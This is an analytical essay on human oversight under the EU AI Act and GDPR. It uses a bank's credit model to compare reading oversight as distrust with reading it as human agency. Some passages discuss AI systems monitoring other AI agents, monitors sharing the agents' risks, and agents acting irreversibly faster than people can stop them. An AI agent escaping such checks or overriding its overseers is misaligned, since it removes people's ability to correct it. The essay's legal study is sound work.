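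The agency reading also leaves much unexplained. Recitals create no duties, and Article 14 does not prohibit the bank from letting its model refuse loans automatically while staff monitor the results. The GDPR can allow this too, with a person stepping in only if the applicant asks. Article 14 also covers software that helps keep water and electricity supplies safe. An engineer oversees a pump to protect people from accidents, not to ensure that a human makes the decisions about them.

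The distrust reading explains the parts of the Act that let outsiders check on vendors and banks, such as the technical documentation, the logs and the fines. It explains less well why the Act leaves the first check to the vendors and banks themselves. A legislature that deeply distrusted vendors would hardly let those that sell credit models assess their own compliance. The bank chooses its own overseers, and the Act does not expressly require anyone to test how well they do their job. Even the two-person check has exceptions for policing and border control. Laux's six principles therefore work better as proposals for strengthening the Act than as a description of it.

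Laux concludes that the essence of human oversight is maintaining human control of technology, and that distrust of overseers serves only to improve their performance and prevent the worst outcomes. This is close to the agency reading, with distrust as the means, so Laux does not hold a pure distrust reading either.

The aim of public acceptance explains why the Act promotes "trustworthy" AI, but not why so many of its duties are invisible to the public. Applicants never see the vendor's instructions for use or the logs, although knowing that a regulator can inspect both may reassure them. If acceptance were the only aim, the appearance of oversight would be enough, but Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

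The voluntary texts tend to emphasize safety. NIST's framework calls for a way to switch off a failing system, and ISO's definition of controllability would allow a second program to do this. That is fine if the purpose is to catch faults, and it could even address distrust of the vendor if someone independent wrote the program. It cannot satisfy the agency reading, because no person would be making the decision.

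If a loan officer has the time, skill and authority to reconsider each refusal, and doing so improves the decisions, the bank could satisfy all four explanations at once.

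## Where the two readings lead to different rules

The two readings lead to different rules when, for example, the officer's review makes decisions worse or another AI system does the reviewing. They then differ on whether the oversight duty lapses once a model has proved reliable, who can claim an explanation, and whether oversight that adds no accuracy has any value.

### A model that is more accurate than its reviewer

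Suppose an independent trial shows that the bank's model is right more often than its officers, and that their overrides add more errors than they remove. Aircraft makers have faced a similar problem. Some build "hard" automation, in which the flight system can overrule the pilot to prevent human error, and others build "soft" automation, which the pilot can overrule. At the bank, hard automation would block a loan whenever the score is above the limit, while soft automation would still let the officer grant it.

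On the distrust reading, the trial is a reason to choose hard automation for most loans. The bank should leave its officers only the kinds of case in which they do better than the model, and spend the time it saves on outside tests. But a system that does well on average can still cause a rare disaster. MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the plane's nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS says that pilots with little training on MCAS hesitated or struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. So even someone who distrusts the officers more than the model has a reason to keep a way to switch the model off.

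On the agency reading, the officer must be able to grant the loan, because if the software can overrule the officer, the officer has not made the decision. Allowing this will add errors, some of which will hurt creditworthy applicants whom the model would have accepted. The bank could reduce that harm by allowing overrides only for reasons the model could not take into account, such as a new job. A milder version of the agency reading might accept hard automation, on the grounds that the board made the decision when it chose the model and set the limit.

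The European Parliament proposed writing this safety argument into the AI Act, through a clause against interfering with a system when that would increase risks, but the final text left it out. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, find the omission hard to understand, because switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery could be fatal. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, partly addresses the problem by requiring the stop procedure to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

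Even Parliament's clause would probably have left the officer free to overrule a score, because point (d) of Article 14(4) separately covers overriding an output "in any particular situation". Parliament's clause belonged to point (e), which covers intervening in the system's operation or stopping it. The law therefore favours soft automation, and so the agency reading. But Article 14(4) applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a vendor could defend hard automation for steps that happen too fast for a person to judge.

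A long record of good results would not end the duty either. High-risk status depends on a system's purpose and area of use, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, so even a flawless credit model would still be high-risk. Its record could at most justify lighter oversight, since oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks.

This fits the agency reading, which does not base the duty on reliability. On the distrust reading, how long the duty lasts depends on whom people distrust. Evidence that the model is reliable should reduce distrust of the model, but not necessarily distrust of the bank. In the health insurance example from Paaßen and colleagues, the customers' distrust can be justified even if the insurer does not overcharge them. A duty based on that kind of distrust would last as long as the insurer had an incentive to overcharge.

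### An officer who never overrides

How strongly a lack of overrides suggests poor review depends on the model's error rate. Suppose an officer reviews 500 refusals and agrees with all of them. If 3% of the refusals were wrong and the officer caught 60% of wrong refusals, we would expect about nine overrides, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 9,000. If only 0.1% were wrong, the chance of none would be 74%.

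The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking how often reviewers override a system and how many errors they detect. It also warns that a system that needs frequent intervention is badly designed and should not be in use. The bank should therefore hope for a low override rate, provided the officers would notice a bad refusal.

Someone who distrusts the officers would test this by planting errors and by having the officers decide some cases without the model. The checklist includes both tests. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly calls for rules that require reviewers to show they can override the model, not just to be present. It compares reviewers to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot.

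The agency reading requires a different test, because an officer who agrees with the score may still be making a decision. An officer who assesses 500 applications before seeing their scores, and reaches the same conclusion as the score each time, has made 500 decisions. But if the officer accepts a score mainly because a machine produced it, the officer has not made a decision, and the EDPS treats this as equivalent to automation. To distinguish the two cases, the bank could ask the officer to justify some refusals without mentioning the score.

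An officer could pass one test and fail the other. An officer who spots every planted default may still be unable to say why the remaining refusals are right. It is also possible to give careful reasons for each refusal and overlook a default on the file that belongs to someone else.

Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, so an officer who never does so does not breach it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that a regulator can hardly verify this ability, which is a good reason for the bank to keep test results. The GDPR is stricter, since EU guidelines quoted by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* state that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

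*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 22 of the GDPR as concerning whether a human took part in the decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as concerning whether oversight was effective. If effectiveness is the test, someone who monitors an automatic system and occasionally steps in may protect applicants better than someone who signs every refusal. A supporter of the distrust reading could readily accept that arrangement, but it is more doubtful on the agency reading because no person decides the ordinary cases.

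### A human decision that is no more accurate

Suppose a refused applicant asks for a person to decide instead, and trials show that the bank's officers are exactly as accurate as the model. On the distrust reading, the bank seems to have no reason to agree, because officers cost more and would make just as many mistakes, though different ones.

A human decision can still help people the model wrongly refused, even if officers make as many mistakes, because they may make different ones. If the model and the officers would each wrongly refuse 50 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants, but only 10 of the same people, a fresh decision by the officers would give loans to 40 of the model's 50. The officers would also accept some people who later default, and the bank would bear that loss. So even a supporter of the distrust reading might want a second opinion for refused applicants, although a sufficiently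 different model could also provide one.

The agency reading supports the request even if the officer would make the same mistakes as the model. *Better together* finds three arguments in the literature for linking human oversight to fairness: people can reduce bias and error, they can be held to account, whereas an AI system has no legal liability, and they can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. Only the first depends on the officer making fewer mistakes. An applicant whose partner died in March may want to tell that to someone who can decide differently, whether or not doing so improves the bank's predictions.

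These benefits are hard to prove. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein (2026) notes that writers have justified human overseers by better performance, the value of human agency and clearer responsibility, but that it is hard to show that overseers deliver any of these. The bank could measure whether applicants feel heard, or whether officers ever change their minds after a conversation, but neither measurement would show how much accuracy it is worth giving up to have a person decide.

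The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions, so a hearing that changes no results would count only if "quality" includes how the bank treats the applicant. Its definition of "effective" oversight is broader and mentions fairness and accountability.

The GDPR gives the applicant a right to human intervention if the refusal was solely automated, regardless of accuracy. However, that intervention can come after the refusal. The Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data protection authorities, considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek recourse only after feeling a decision's effects (*Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems*, 2025). The AI Act gives the applicant no right to a human decision.

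### An explanation that helps only one side

The vendor's engineers have a chart showing that scores jump whenever the length of an applicant's credit history is missing from the file. The chart helps them find and fix the fault, but an applicant could not make sense of it. A letter saying that the applicant would have got the loan without two late payments shows the applicant what to contest, but it would not have led the engineers to the missing data.

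On the distrust reading, the chart matters more, because explanations exist to help someone catch faults. The vendor owes them to its own engineers, the bank's risk team and the authorities, and the applicant needs one mainly as an extra check on the data. On the agency reading, the applicant is entitled to the letter even if it never reveals an error, and the officer has to understand the reasons well enough to defend them.

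These duties are legally separate, so documents that satisfy Annex IV and Article 13 of the AI Act may not contain what the bank needs to answer an applicant under Article 86 or the GDPR.

The officer's need for explanation falls between the engineers' and the applicant's. Griesel and Matschak think that an explanation only a machine can read would probably not be enough for effective oversight, and the EDPS's checklist calls for plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasons for each decision. But the legislators reduced how much the officer must understand. The Commission's original draft required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while the final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Griesel and Matschak note that complete understanding would hardly be feasible for partly autonomous systems.

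### An AI system as the overseer

The bank could also have a second AI system check every refusal, which would be quicker and probably cheaper than employing officers. In *The red flag for AI?*, the cyber security specialist Matt Palmer compares compulsory human review to a British law of 1865 that made someone walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle with a red flag. Palmer argues that a genuinely different AI model can review decisions at least as well as a person, without slowing everything down.

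Under the distrust reading, a machine can in principle be the overseer, as long as it is independent. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the model's 300 wrong decisions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 3 of the same errors. If both were trained on loan records that include few recent immigrants, they may miss the same cases, and the number missed by both could be as high as 30. Buying the second reviewer from another vendor would therefore not be enough by itself to make it independent.

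*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises two further objections. One is that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. The bank could partly answer this by letting the reviewing system hold back a refusal until a person has looked at it. The other is that AI agents that monitor other agents are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch. This is harder to answer, since someone then has to check the reviewing system.

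On the agency reading, better reviewing software would not solve the problem, because even when two systems agree, no person has decided the applicant's case. The AI could help the officer, for instance by pointing out a mismatch between a bank statement and the file, but could not replace them. Palmer partly concedes this by accepting that a human should remain to hear the person in a small class of decisions that seriously affect them. Refusing a loan could well belong to that class.

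Article 14 supports the agency reading here. It requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system. According to Griesel and Matschak, this wording is clearer than the Commission's draft, which assigned some oversight measures to a "user" that could be a company. An AI system is neither a company nor a natural person. A comment in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a Commission-hosted forum, suggests that people need not carry out every oversight activity themselves. This is compatible with Article 14, which lets vendors build oversight measures into their software, but the software has to support a human overseer.

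People may not be able to oversee the system effectively, especially if the bank uses an AI agent to assess applications and pay out loans. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse what it does. Someone must foresee what should trigger an automatic shutdown, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. The bank cannot simply undo a loan once the borrower has spent the money.

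*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough when irreversible actions leave an unacceptable risk. It recommends measures such as a confirmation prompt before the agent takes any high-impact action. A prompt keeps a person in charge of the payment if that person has time to check it. If the agent sends hundreds of prompts a day, the bank has a reason to slow the agent down under both readings.

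### How much depends on the model being opaque

The table shows whether an opaque model could pass on each reading, whatever the current law requires.

| Situation | Distrust reading | Agency reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model is more accurate than the officer | Yes, if outsiders confirm its record | Only if the officer can still depart from the score and defend the decision |
| The officer never overrides | Yes, if the officer catches planted errors | Only if the officer has reasons besides the score |
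| The applicant wants a human decision | Yes, even if the bank declines | Only if a person decides afresh |
| Only engineers understand the explanation | Yes | No |
| Only the applicant understands the explanation | Only if other tests would reveal faults | Yes, as far as the applicant is concerned |
| Another AI system is the only overseer | Yes, if its errors are different enough | No |

Replacing the 500 trees with a scorecard would help most in the second and fourth rows, because the officer could consider each criterion and the applicant could follow the points. It would not help in the third row if the bank still declined to let a person decide. It would not change the last row either, because under purely automatic supervision no person would make the decision, even with a scorecard. An officer who adds up a scorecard's points and signs the result without further thought also fails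 to meet the requirement under the agency reading.

### What neither reading accepts

A reviewer who approves everything without looking fails both tests, because they neither catch errors nor make decisions. Regulators also reject this arrangement. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Bermuda, the Global Privacy Assembly insists in its resolution that oversight be effective, informed and empowered, not merely symbolic.

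Such a reviewer can even make matters worse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented. The vendor and the bank then have less reason to fix the model. Under the EDPS's checklist, the bank would respond to a bad refusal by looking for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. The checklist also recommends a maximum workload for each shift and giving overseers the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisals. An officer needs both safeguards to catch errors, and needs them just as much to make a decision that is really their own.
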